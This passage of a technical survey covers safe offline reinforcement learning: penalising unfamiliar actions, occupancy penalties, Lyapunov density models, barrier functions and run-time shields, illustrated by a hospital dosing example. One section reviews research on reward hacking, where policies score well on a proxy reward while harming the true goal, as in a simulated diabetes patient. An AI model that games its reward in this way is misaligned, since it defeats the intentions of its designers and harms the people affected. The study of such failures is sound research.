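*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) comes closer to the guardian because its method, CPQ, also treats unfamiliarity as a cost. Xu, Zhan and Zhu object to the obvious approach of limiting the expected cost while keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy, because a policy that matches the data can break the cost limit if some of the recorded behaviour was unsafe. Deleting the unsafe records avoids the conflict but may also delete the records with the highest rewards.

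CPQ instead learns one value for reward, $Q_r$, and another for safety cost, $Q_c$, in two steps.

1. It raises the estimated cost of OOD actions above the limit $\bar c$. A network trained on the records compresses each action, given its state, into a code. If the code is far from those of typical actions, CPQ treats the action as OOD and adds a term to the training error that pushes up its $Q_c$. In practice, Xu and colleagues aim for 1.5 times the limit.
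2. It updates the reward value using only next actions whose estimated cost is within the limit. Let $m(s',a')$ be 1 if $Q_c(s',a')$ is at most $\bar c$ and 0 if it is higher. The target for the reward value is then

$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[m(s',a')\,Q_r(s',a')\right]$$

An action that exceeds the limit contributes zero, as in Liu and colleagues' filter. CPQ then applies the same test when choosing the policy, which Xu and colleagues count as a third step.

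With a limit of 10, CPQ pushes the cost of an unfamiliar action towards 15. The cost of an earlier decision includes the discounted cost of what follows, so a decision that usually leads to unfamiliar actions also gets a high cost. This helps CPQ avoid such decisions, but it makes the cost ambiguous. An estimate of 12 could mean that patients are likely to be harmed or that clinicians rarely chose that treatment. Xu and colleagues also found that the inflated costs spread to ordinary actions near the boundary, and that using them to update the policy directly did not work well.

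The guardian avoids this confusion by giving unfamiliarity its own cost and budget. The larger difference is what triggers the cost. CPQ's detector flags actions that are unusual for the state, so it never flags a common action in a rare state.

### Ten ordinary decisions in a row

In the dose example, clinicians raise the dose with probability 0.4 at every level, so an action threshold accepts every raise if it is below 0.4 and none if it is above. No threshold accepts the early raises and rejects the last, even though ten raises in a row occur in only about one in 10,000 episodes ($0.4^{10}$).

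Measuring how far the policy's action probabilities are from the clinicians' does not help much either. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move further apart. The table gives the divergence at each decision and the share of patients who reach a decision at level 9.

| Policy | KL divergence per decision | Patients who reach level 9 |
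|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (raise with probability 0.4) | 0 | 0.03% |
| Raise with probability 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.0% |
| Raise with probability 0.8 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Always raise | 0.92 | 100% |
| Never raise | 0.51 | 0% |

A limit on action probabilities can be both too loose and too strict. Doubling the probability of a dose increase, from 0.4 to 0.8, multiplies the chance of nine increases in a row by $2^9$, or 512. A limit of 0.4 on the divergence allows that policy but rules out one that never raises the dose, even though a patient whose dose never rises stays at level 0, the best-documented state in the dataset.

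Tightening the limit eventually keeps patients away from level 9, because a policy with exactly the clinicians' action probabilities visits each state as often as they do. But the limit must be tighter for longer episodes, and a tighter limit leaves less room to improve on the clinicians in any state.

### The reply from unlimited data

With unlimited data, testing only the action would be enough to keep a learned policy within the behaviour policy's support. If the behaviour policy can reach a state and sometimes takes a certain action there, it can also reach every state that can follow. A learned policy that starts in a supported state and takes only supported actions can therefore never leave the support, however many steps it takes.

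Fujimoto and colleagues prove a version of this for finite datasets. They call a dataset coherent if every recorded next state is also the starting state of another record, unless the episode ends there. Records of complete episodes satisfy this automatically. If the dataset is coherent and each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, a policy that stays within the recorded state-action pairs can be evaluated without error, and their simplest algorithm converges to the best such policy. One record per pair is enough, since repeating the action would give the same result.

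Patients given the same treatment do not all respond alike, and Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that problems with random outcomes may require infinitely many samples. In the dose example, the hospital would need about 95,000 episodes to expect ten records of the tenth raise. Each further decision multiplies that number by 2.5, so it would need about 900 million for a twentieth raise in a row. The reply is correct with unlimited data, but the data it requires grows exponentially with the length of the treatment.

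It also assumes that patients treated under the learned policy will start from the same range of states as those in the recorded episodes, respond in the same way and receive treatment for no longer. In the dose example, longer treatment could require decisions at level 10, which no recorded episode contains.

The argument also fails, for a different reason, if an action needs a minimum number of records to count as in-distribution. Raising the dose at level 8 is in-distribution, but it leads to level 9, where neither action is. Even a joint classifier accepts that raise, and only the OOD cost of the next decision penalises it.

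### Testing the difference

Liu and colleagues built two small decision problems, one with two decisions per episode and the other with ten, to show how finite data can affect action-only methods. In both, the best policy leads to a particular goal state, and the data cover that policy. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times at each of several dataset sizes and counted how often it found the best policy.

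BCQ and BEAR failed on the ten-step problem, a "combination lock" with two actions. Both methods accept an action if it is likely enough in its state, so they also relied on value estimates from states that were rare in the data. Liu and colleagues tested table-based versions of these methods, in which BEAR is the same algorithm as BCQ with a threshold above zero, so the two failures are not independent.

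SPIBB avoids that failure when it is given the true behaviour policy. Liu and colleagues had it estimate the policy from the data, as a hospital would have to, and it did poorly on the two-step problem, which includes rare transitions. In a state with only a few records, the estimated behaviour policy is unreliable too, so copying it is no longer a safe fallback. SPIBB also still uses the state's uncertain value when it evaluates earlier decisions.

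More data made the competing methods worse before it made them better. The rare events were absent from a small dataset and appeared in a larger one just often enough to produce misleading estimates, which only a very large dataset corrected. The same would happen at level 9 of the dose example. With 100 episodes, there is a 97 percent chance that no patient reaches that level. With 10,000, about three decisions are made there, and if treatment at that level harms one patient in ten, there is a 73 percent chance that none of the three records includes harm. A million episodes would provide about 262 decisions, enough for a reasonable estimate.

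Liu and colleagues' own algorithms succeeded on both problems because they accepted a state-action pair only if it had at least ten records. The filter replaced the values of pairs in a rare state with zero, so a few lucky results there could not make the path to that state look attractive. The two problems prove that these failures can happen, but Liu and colleagues designed them for that purpose, so they are little evidence of how often such failures happen elsewhere.

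They also tested the filter on balancing a pole on a moving cart, with 10,000 transitions spread over 10,000 possible states. Their algorithm was the only method that beat both imitation and unrestricted learning at every level of noise in the data. However, the published comparison uses the best threshold for each method, which an offline learner could not reliably identify. In most individual settings they tried, their algorithm only tied with SPIBB.

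The most direct test used a simulated hopping robot and 100,000 recorded transitions. Liu and colleagues added a filter to BCQ that gives zero future value to any next state less likely than 98 percent of recorded states. Without the filter, BCQ at first did better than imitation, but its performance collapsed as training continued. With the filter, it did not collapse. According to the appendix, the filtered version also samples next actions directly from the generative model, without BCQ's adjustment, although Liu and colleagues call the filter the only difference. The result therefore supports filtering states but doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

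### Bringing the policy back to familiar states

A guardian limits how often the policy leaves the training data while it runs in the learned model, but does not train the policy to handle a patient who ends up outside the data anyway. Mao and colleagues identify three ways this can happen: the policy takes an unfamiliar action, chance produces an unfamiliar state, or something external disturbs the system, as wind might push a robot. Standard offline training never updates the policy in such states, so its actions there are uncontrolled.

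Their remedy is OOD state correction. They add random noise to a recorded state $s$ to create a nearby state $\hat s$, and use a learned model to predict where the policy's action would lead from $\hat s$. Training then moves that prediction closer to the next state $s'$ that actually followed $s$ in the records. Earlier methods treated all recorded next states alike, which can steer a policy back to familiar but poor states. Mao and colleagues' method, SCAS, gives each transition the weight

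$$\frac{\exp(\alpha V(s'))}{\exp(\alpha V(s))}$$

so that transitions to more valuable states count for more. At $\alpha = 1$, a transition that raises the value by 1 has about seven times the weight of one that lowers it by 1.

Each trained policy controlled a simulated running robot for 50,000 steps, and the states it visited were plotted. Policies trained with CQL and TD3+BC, another method that keeps actions close to the recorded ones, often reached states unlike any in the data, and those states had extremely low values. The SCAS policy stayed almost entirely within the data. This is direct evidence that restraining actions does not keep a policy among familiar states, although the plot shows many-dimensional states in only two dimensions.

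State correction by itself seems to add little to benchmark scores. SDC, an earlier method that combines it with CQL, totals 714.6 on the 12 robot datasets, barely above CQL alone, and a similar method, OSR, totals only 606.7. SCAS totals 810.1, about 101 points more than CQL, but 90 of those points come from the four datasets for the hopping robot, and weighting by value probably accounts for much of its advantage. SCAS more clearly improves robustness. When Mao and colleagues added noise to the actions during testing, it lost less performance than CQL, TD3+BC and SDC.

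State correction could complement a guardian, but it relies on the learned model in states just outside the data, where the guardian would reject the model's predictions. It is most likely to work after small disturbances. A robot that leans slightly too far can often return to a familiar posture, but there may be no treatment that returns a deteriorating patient to a familiar state.

### Penalising where a policy goes

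Research on a different problem, reward hacking, led to a similar conclusion. Reward hacking happens when a policy scores well on the reward it was given but badly on what its designers wanted. A common defence is to penalise differences between the new policy and a trusted base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares penalties on action probabilities with penalties on occupancy, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state or state-action pair.

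One example is a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the training reward prioritises keeping the cost of insulin low. The trained policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision, so its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's. Over time, these small differences take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

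The table gives the median true reward from five training runs in three of their simulators, with each kind of penalty set to its best strength. Higher is better, and the glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

| Training | Glucose | Pandemic policy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| Action penalty (KL) | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
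| State-action occupancy penalty (χ²) | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |

Both penalties prevented the worst outcomes. For glucose, however, the action penalty prevented reward hacking only by ruling out any improvement over the base policy, while the occupancy penalty achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought (−43.4). The occupancy penalty's advantage was much smaller in traffic.

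The χ² divergence in the table is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, averaged over the pairs that the new policy visits, minus 1. It can therefore be very large when the new policy visits pairs that the base policy rarely visits. In the dose example without discounting, always raising the dose has a χ² divergence of about 1,024, and the decision at level 9 accounts for 93 percent of that. The action divergence is the same at every level, so level 9 accounts for only a tenth of it. Never raising the dose has a χ² divergence of about 5.7, so an occupancy penalty ranks the two policies far more sensibly than a limit on actions does.

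Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound. Let $r$ be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward under the base policy, and let $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ be the new policy's gains over the base policy in true reward and training reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation. If the new policy visits no pair that the base policy never visits, then

$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

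With a correlation of 0.9 and a divergence of 1,024, the training reward would have to improve by about 14 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any true improvement. There is also a proof that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general guarantee of this kind.

The two penalties are the same when there is only one decision, because the policy cannot influence the state it faces. Laidlaw and colleagues treat the usual training of chatbots on human preferences as such a case, and expect the difference to matter once language models act over many turns or use tools. For the same reason, an action-only method can be enough for a single treatment decision but not for a long course of treatment.

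This evidence applies only partly to offline learning. It comes from policies trained with full access to a simulator, and the error was in the reward rather than in missing data. An occupancy penalty also discourages any change in how often the policy visits a state-action pair, even where the data cover that pair well. A guardian lets the policy change freely within the accepted region, so it would not penalise a policy for never raising the dose.

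*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) argues that any constraint around a safe reference policy forces a trade-off between preventing hacking and allowing legitimate improvement. Its learner instead compares two short training runs, one with a new experience and one without, and discards the experience if its current estimates rate the policy trained with it as worse. This method needs no reference policy, but its initial data must be free of hacking. It also relies on screening new experience as it arrives, and an offline learner receives none.

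### Closeness to recorded actions in 2026

New methods still rely on staying close to the behaviour policy's actions. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) frames the task as maximising reward under two limits, one on expected cost and one on the divergence between the new policy's actions and the recorded ones. The method enforces the second limit by generating actions with a network trained on the records. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar formulation, and its training objective includes a term that keeps generated actions close to recorded ones.

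Keswani and colleagues make the policy's caution depend on the state. Their method estimates the worst future safety violation from each state and samples from a narrower range of actions as that estimate approaches a violation. It met the cost limits on every task they tested from a standard benchmark for safe offline learning. But the estimate doesn't account for how familiar a state is. If a rare state has only a few records and none led to harm, the method may judge it safe and sample from the widest range of actions there.

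Methods that optimise reward alone show the same reliance. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines CQL's conservatism with updates that follow recorded episodes over several steps. This brings the learned values closer to those of the behaviour policy, which Kim and Oh describe as implicit regularisation towards that policy. Their method reduces CQL's excessive pessimism and outperforms earlier single-step methods on the D4RL robot tasks. Using several recorded steps also makes each update depend less on an untested estimate of the next state's value, but it does not limit how often the finished policy may visit states that the data barely cover.

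## Staying in-distribution over a whole trajectory, and shields at run time

Checking one state-action pair at a time is the simplest method to run at a bedside, but it ignores where an action leads. In the dose example, the check accepts raising the dose at level 8 and gives no warning until the patient is at level 9, where the guardian rejects both actions. The OOD cost penalises such a path during training, but only in simulation.

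### Regions a policy never has to leave

Engineers face the same problem with physical limits. A car five metres from a wall at 100 kilometres an hour has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore look for a control-invariant set, which is a set of states where some choice of actions can always keep the system inside the set. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to state-action pairs. After any pair in the set, some choice of later actions must keep every later pair in the set.

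The pairs that the guardian accepts in the dose example do not form such a set, because raising the dose at level 8 leads out of it. Removing that one pair is enough, since a patient at level 8 or below can then stay at their current level forever.

The "for ever" condition is stricter than a ten-decision episode requires. Of the 17 expected raises at level 8, about 14 come at the tenth and last decision, after which nobody has to choose a dose at level 9. The control-invariant set still excludes these 14 because the state does not include the number of decisions left.

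The same gap in the state also makes the in-distribution set too large. No recorded patient has more than two decisions at level 8. Staying at that level for 20 decisions counts as in-distribution only because the state leaves out how long the patient has been on the dose.

### Lyapunov density models

Kang and colleagues' method borrows from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system can stay near a chosen resting point. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, similar to energy, and some action can always keep that number from rising. A Lyapunov density model replaces the resting point with regions that the training data covers well.

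Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows a pair, and $P(s,a)$ the pair's density in the data. A continuous function $G$ is a Lyapunov density model if every pair meets two conditions:

1. Some next action $a'$ satisfies $G(s,a) \ge G(f(s,a),a')$.
2. $G(s,a) \ge -\log P(s,a)$.

The pairs with $G(s,a) \le -\log c$ form a sublevel set of $G$. By condition 1, a policy in this set can always choose a next action that keeps $G$ from rising, so it can stay in the set for ever. By condition 2, every pair in the set has a density of at least $c$. Together, these give the main theorem, that every sublevel set is control-invariant and lies inside the well-covered region.

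Many functions meet both conditions, and the most useful one gives the largest sets. To find it, Kang and colleagues start with $G = -\log P$ and repeat this update, which they call a backup:

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\left\{-\log P(s,a),\; \min_{a'} G(f(s,a),a')\right\}$$

Each pair's score becomes the lower of its own density and the highest density the policy can maintain afterwards. The dose example shows this effect using expected records instead of densities.

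| Pair | Its own records | Lowest count on the best path from there |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at level 7 | 184 | 184 |
| Raise at level 7 | 123 | 25 |
| Hold at level 8 | 25 | 25 |
| Raise at level 8 | 17 | 1.6 |
| Hold at level 9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Raise at level 9 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring at least 10 records in the second column rules out raising at level 8 but still allows it at level 7, because a patient who reaches level 8 can hold there.

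Checking ordinary densities further ahead does not solve the problem in general. Kang and colleagues construct a corridor in which an agent earns a reward for each step to the right. Suppose that the agent's planner looks ten steps ahead. The data cover ten steps in either direction. The steps to the left end in a place where the agent can stay, but at the right end of the corridor the data are spread so thinly over many actions that each one is rare. All ten steps to the right pass the check, so the agent goes right, and by the time its planner looks far enough ahead to reach the end, the data contain no step back. The same failure occurs with a planner that looks further ahead if the corridor is longer. With $G$ as the constraint, even the first step to the right fails the check.

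The share of the data that a control-invariant set retains depends on the policy that collected the data. Kang and colleagues calculated $G$ for a simple system that spirals outward when left alone. With data from small random actions, the region of high density shrank to a very small set because those actions could not stop the spiral. Most of the region remained when the data came from a controller that steadied the system. Records from clinicians who mostly keep patients stable should be more like the second case.

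### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that a state and an action determine the next state exactly. This is true of the dose level but not of a patient's blood pressure. Kang and colleagues extend the method to systems whose state is only partly observable, but the guarantee then covers only the average next observation. If a drug raises blood pressure by 20 in half of all patients and lowers it by 20 in the other half, the average change is zero, so the guarantee covers a path that no patient follows.

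Learning $G$ from data introduces further errors. The minimum in the backup favours actions whose $G$ is underestimated, just as the maximum in Q-learning favours actions whose value is overestimated. Kang and colleagues counter this by reversing CQL's penalty so that it raises $G$ for unfamiliar actions.

They also prove a bound for a learned $G$, but it becomes weak when the threshold $c$ is low, because it divides the average fitting error by $c$. Suppose $c$ is one in 10,000, as in the dose example, the average error is the same, and errors accumulate over ten steps. The guaranteed density is then at least 22,000 times lower than $c$.

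A discount factor also weakens the guarantee. It multiplies $-\log P$ by $\gamma$ at each step, which makes rare pairs far in the future look more common than they are. Kang and colleagues describe the effect the other way round. Even with no fitting error, a threshold of 1 percent at $\gamma = 0.9$ guarantees a density of only about one in 540,000 ten steps later. Kang and colleagues used 0.9 for their glucose task and no discount for the other two.

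### Testing the density constraint

In the three tasks, a simulated hopping robot had to reach a target position, a lunar lander had to reach a landing pad, and a patient's blood glucose had to stay near a set level. The datasets held about 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million transitions, respectively. At each step, a planner sampled 1,024 random actions (8,000 for the lander) and took the one with the highest predicted reward among those that passed a constraint. Kang and colleagues compared four versions of the planner. Three based the constraint on $G$, the plain density, and disagreement among five learned models, respectively, and the fourth had no constraint.

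The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. Density and disagreement both helped, and $G$ performed best on all three tasks, with five training runs for each. Results depended heavily on the threshold. The hopping robot fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to the target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one, staying in-distribution but making no progress.

The experimental design favoured $G$ in at least two ways. The planner looked only one step ahead, the setting in which a plain density check takes least account of later states. Before training $G$ for the robot and the lander, Kang and colleagues also labelled the recorded points where an episode ended early as low-density. Those points are mostly failures, such as falls, and the plain density constraint had no such labels. Part of the advantage on these two tasks may therefore come from information about failure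 rather than from looking ahead. The glucose task had no such labels, so its results are cleaner evidence for the method.

### Staying with high probability

When outcomes are random, a set that the system can never leave may be tiny or empty. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) require only that, from every state in the set, some policy can keep the system inside for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If $N = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a policy can keep the system inside for 20 steps with probability at least $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 percent.

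Their algorithm starts with a region declared safe. For each state, it calculates a cautious lower bound on the probability of staying in the region, then removes the states whose bound is too low. A smaller region is harder to stay in, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until no more states drop out. To calculate the bounds, it assumes that every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. A designer could replace the declared safe region with the set of states where a guardian accepts at least one action, which would give a version of Kang and colleagues' idea for random outcomes.

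Hashimoto and colleagues also point out that the data used to find a set cannot be used to certify it, because a search over many candidate sets tends to end on one that, by chance, looks better on those data than it is. Their remedy is to collect a second, independent dataset and test the finished set on that. A hospital could come close to this by setting aside all the records of some patients. Setting aside random records would not work as well, because records from the same patient would end up in both datasets.

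### Barrier functions

A control barrier function does a similar job for systems that move continuously, such as robots. It is a function $B(x)$ of the state that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. At every state, some action must satisfy

$$\frac{dB}{dt} + \kappa B(x) \ge 0$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of $B$.) If $B$ is the distance to the edge in metres and $\kappa$ is 1 per second, a robot 10 metres from the edge may approach it at up to 10 metres per second. At 1 metre it may approach at 1 metre per second, and at the edge it may not approach at all. A safety filter takes the action that a controller proposes and replaces it with the closest action that meets the condition.

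*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) describes an earlier method by Castañeda and colleagues, the in-distribution barrier function, which keeps a system among familiar states. The method needs only recordings of safe behaviour. It trains a policy to imitate the recordings, then samples random actions in each recorded state. If the imitating policy would be unlikely to take an action, the method labels the predicted next state as out-of-distribution. It then trains the barrier function $B$ to be positive at recorded states and negative at those labelled out-of-distribution.

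The method's weak point is that an unusual action can lead to an ordinary state. If a robot turns left where every recorded robot turned right, it may join a path that other robots used every day. The method then labels the same place both familiar and unfamiliar.

Tabbara and Sibai's own method learns from recorded states labelled safe or unsafe. It gives unfamiliar states no hard label, and instead adds a term modelled on CQL that lowers $B$ at the states random actions would lead to. They compared the filters on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, once with its position as input and once with overhead camera images. The table shows their results averaged over two controllers trained by imitation, one on all the recordings and the other on only the safe ones.

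| Filter | Position: reached goal | Position: collided | Images: reached goal | Images: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 14.1% | 95% | 29% |
| Ordinary learned barrier | 94.5% | 0% | 73% | 11% |
| In-distribution barrier | 8.7% | 1.7% | 97% | 12% |
| Tabbara and Sibai's barrier | 94.1% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The in-distribution barrier almost stopped the robot from reaching its goal when the input was the robot's position. Tabbara and Sibai attribute this to conflicting labels, since the recorded paths ran close together in that setting. With images as input, the recordings lay further apart, and the same method cut collisions by more than half. Tabbara and Sibai ran this competing method themselves and found it sensitive to its density threshold, so careful tuning might improve these results.

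On two robots with a speed limit, Tabbara and Sibai's filter had the lowest average cost of the three, at 0.59 and 0.31, where a cost below 1 counts as safe. The in-distribution barrier averaged 5.1 and 2.23, well above the costs without any filter. Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee for their filter. It also uses a single number for both danger and unfamiliarity, which makes that number ambiguous, as CPQ's inflated costs were.

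### What a shield is

A safety filter is one kind of shield, a component that checks actions at run time. In Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield is formally a map from each state to a set of allowed actions. The usual way to choose the set is to calculate a risk for every state-action pair:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho(s'), \qquad \text{shield}(s) = \{a : \text{risk}(s,a) \le \delta\}$$

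Here $\rho(s')$ is the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$. The risk of an action is therefore its risk when followed by the safest possible behaviour.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) distinguishes two ways to apply a shield. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the policy choose first and replaces the chosen action only if it is too risky.

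Limiting the risk of each decision does not limit the risk over the whole episode. If $\delta$ is 5 percent and the policy takes a 5 percent risk at each of 20 decisions, it reaches an unsafe state in 64 percent of episodes. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores risks already taken, which keeps it simple enough to calculate.

A shield that looks too few steps ahead has the same weakness as a one-step density check. In one test by Brorholt and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shielded policy took the risky road and ended up in an unsafe state 40.1 percent of the time. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and never ended up in an unsafe state. In another test, where an agent collected rewards near a gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6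 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 percent, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

### How a shield differs from a guardian

A shield usually enforces a stated safety property, such as "blood oxygen stays above 92 percent", while a guardian keeps the policy within its training data.

| | Guardian with an OOD budget | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | During training, in the learned model | At every decision, during training, in use or both |
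| What it needs | Recorded state-action pairs | A definition of "unsafe" and transition probabilities, or limits on them |
| What it limits | The expected number of visits to unfamiliar pairs | The probability of an unsafe event |
| If it rejects every action | The visit adds to the cost, and the policy acts anyway | A fallback rule chooses an action |

The main obstacle to shielding is that it needs transition probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer describe the work of writing a formal model of the environment that keeps only the details relevant to safety, and built a library that generates such models automatically for a family of small grid worlds. Nobody has a comparable model of a patient with sepsis. A guardian avoids this problem, although its OOD budget still requires a learned model.

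A guardian accepts the widely used drug that harmed a fifth of patients, but a shield with a 5 percent risk limit blocks it. Whether the shield allows a drug with three records and no recorded harm depends on where the shield's probabilities come from. If it treats the recorded frequencies as exact, it estimates the risk as zero and allows the drug.

### Shields built from data

A shield can account for limited data by replacing each estimated probability with a range. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion. The shield then uses the worst-case probabilities within these ranges.

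Suppose an action in the dose example either harms the patient immediately or not at all, and none of its $n$ records shows harm. The upper end of a 95 percent interval for the risk is then $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$.

| Pair | Records, all without harm | Estimated risk | Upper end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise at level 0 | 9,940 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Raise at level 8 | 17 | 0% | 20% |
| Raise at level 9 | 1 | 0% | 97.5% |

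With a risk limit of 5 percent, a shield that relies on the estimates allows all three actions, while a robust shield allows only the first. With no recorded harm, an action needs 72 records to pass the robust shield, or 131 if all 20 ranges in the example are to be correct together with 95 percent confidence. The robust shield sets a minimum count, as a guardian does, but this count follows from the accepted risk and rises with even one recorded case of harm.

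The paper proves that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy the shield permits keeps the probability of a violation below the chosen limit over the whole episode. The shield tracks how much of the allowed risk remains at each step, so a policy that has already taken a risk can take less afterwards. Such a guarantee also requires assuming a minimum probability for every possible outcome, because otherwise no number of records can rule out an outcome that never appears in the data. If the minimum is 1 percent, about 368 records with the same outcome are enough to rule out any other at 95 percent confidence.

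In tests on two versions of each of three small environments, including a Pac-Man game, the robust shields stayed within the safety limit at every sample size where they could be built. Shields that relied on estimates often exceeded the limit with small and moderate samples. For one version of Pac-Man, small samples gave probability ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Larger samples raised the rewards towards those of a shield that used the true probabilities. These tests drew up to 20,000 samples for every state-action pair from a simulator, whereas a hospital's records have no samples for most pairs.

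Brorholt and colleagues tried a more realistic way of collecting data, in which the program learns the probabilities while it acts and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. They assumed the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In most of their five environments, training with this adaptive shield produced about as many violations as training with a shield calculated from the true probabilities.

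A cautious shield of this kind cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one with little data. In an aircraft collision task, the program found an imperfect route early. The route's ranges narrowed as the program used it, so it looked safer than less explored routes, and the shield kept the program on it even though a safer route might have existed. Brorholt and colleagues found that cautious ranges therefore do not always produce safer policies. The wide ranges made the shield act much like a guardian, which also favors familiar actions. To learn about other routes, their program ignores the shield in the 5 percent of steps where it explores at random, which would be hard to justify with patients.

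PROSH, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, needs no transition probabilities. It gives each episode a risk budget, which is the expected cost that the policy may still incur. A separate network, called a backup critic, estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. When the policy's proposal would exceed the budget, the shield chooses randomly between that proposal and the action with the lowest estimated cost. For example, if the remaining budget is 0.5, the proposed action has an estimated cost of 1.0 and the safest has 0.2, the shield chooses the safest with probability 0.625. Ignoring discounting, this brings the expected cost down to 0.5.

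The expected cost can exceed the budget by up to about $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error at any pair. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2. In six simulated robot tasks with limits of 5 or 10, PROSH stayed under the limit throughout training on two tasks and after a short initial period on two more. On the remaining two, which involved driving around hazards, it had occasional small violations and earned less reward than some methods that were not as safe. Only one of the five competing methods was comparably safe, and it usually earned less reward than PROSH. PROSH learned by acting in the simulator, which let it correct its critic. When a policy is learned from fixed records, the largest error may lie at a pair the data never cover, and then the bound guarantees very little.

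### When a shield rejects every action

A shield needs a fallback for when no action passes its check. Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield allows only the actions with the lowest risk, while Brorholt and colleagues' shield allows any action whose risk is within 1 percentage point of the lowest. Kang and colleagues' planner switches to a policy trained to minimize $G$. PROSH takes the action with the lowest estimated cost when even that cost exceeds its budget.

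These rules depend on a reliable ranking of the actions, but the ranking is least reliable in unfamiliar states. If level 9 in the dose example has one record of raising the dose and two of holding it, all without harm, the robust upper bounds on risk are 97.5 percent for raising and 84 percent for holding. A fallback rule would hold the dose, but only because holding has one more record.

A designer can also fix the fallback action in advance. Pranger and Könighofer suggest braking or doing nothing, which works for a vehicle that is safe once it stops. In intensive care, doing nothing is also a treatment decision, and withholding a drug from a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may be the most dangerous choice.

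Choosing actions carefully cannot prevent every departure from the training data, because the environment alone can cause one. Suppose that at each decision a patient has a 1 percent chance of a complication that the records hardly cover, whatever the treatment. Over 20 decisions, about 18 percent of patients will leave the in-distribution region under any policy. A shield can't prevent this by blocking actions, since every action carries the same risk. Knowing the exact probabilities wouldn't help either, as it would only confirm that no suitable control-invariant set exists.

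In Hashimoto and colleagues' procedure, a run that leaves the set ends or starts again. Kidambi and colleagues' HALT state does much the same in simulation, but clinicians can't restart a patient's treatment from the beginning.

Shields can also push a system out of distribution. Tabbara and Sibai note that a filter changes the controller's actions, so the system visits different states from those in the filter's training data. The usual remedy is to run the filter, record the states the system visits and retrain the filter on them, which is impossible with a fixed dataset. A hospital that adds a shield to a finished policy should therefore simulate the two together and recalculate the OOD cost, because the earlier figure was for the policy without the shield.

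The guardian's classifier can still serve as an alarm when a patient's state is already outside the training data. It can run at the bedside on each new state, and if it rejects every treatment, the program can stop recommending doses and call a clinician. The clinician may not have seen such a case either, but can examine the patient and use medical knowledge that the records do not contain. Handing over takes time, so the alarm should sound while a familiar treatment is still available. A score that accounts for future states, as $G$ does, can give that warning when the treatment is moving the patient toward states outside the data, but not when the cause is a sudden complication.

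## From in-distribution to safe: the guarantee premise by premise

Keeping a policy among familiar state-action pairs makes it safe only if the learned model is accurate on those pairs and small errors at single steps do not add up to large ones over a whole treatment. Yan and colleagues address both conditions with a corollary and two theorems, with formulas in their May 2025 preprint. They claim the same kinds of guarantee in words in their conference abstract.

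### How the results connect

By Corollary 1, any policy that satisfies the constraints of the guarded problem stays in the in-distribution region for every step up to $H$ with probability at least $1-\delta-\beta$. $\delta$ is the probability from Theorem 1 that the guardian accepts pairs outside the true region, and $\beta$ is the probability from Lemma 1 of leaving the accepted set. The errors already described in both results also affect the corollary.

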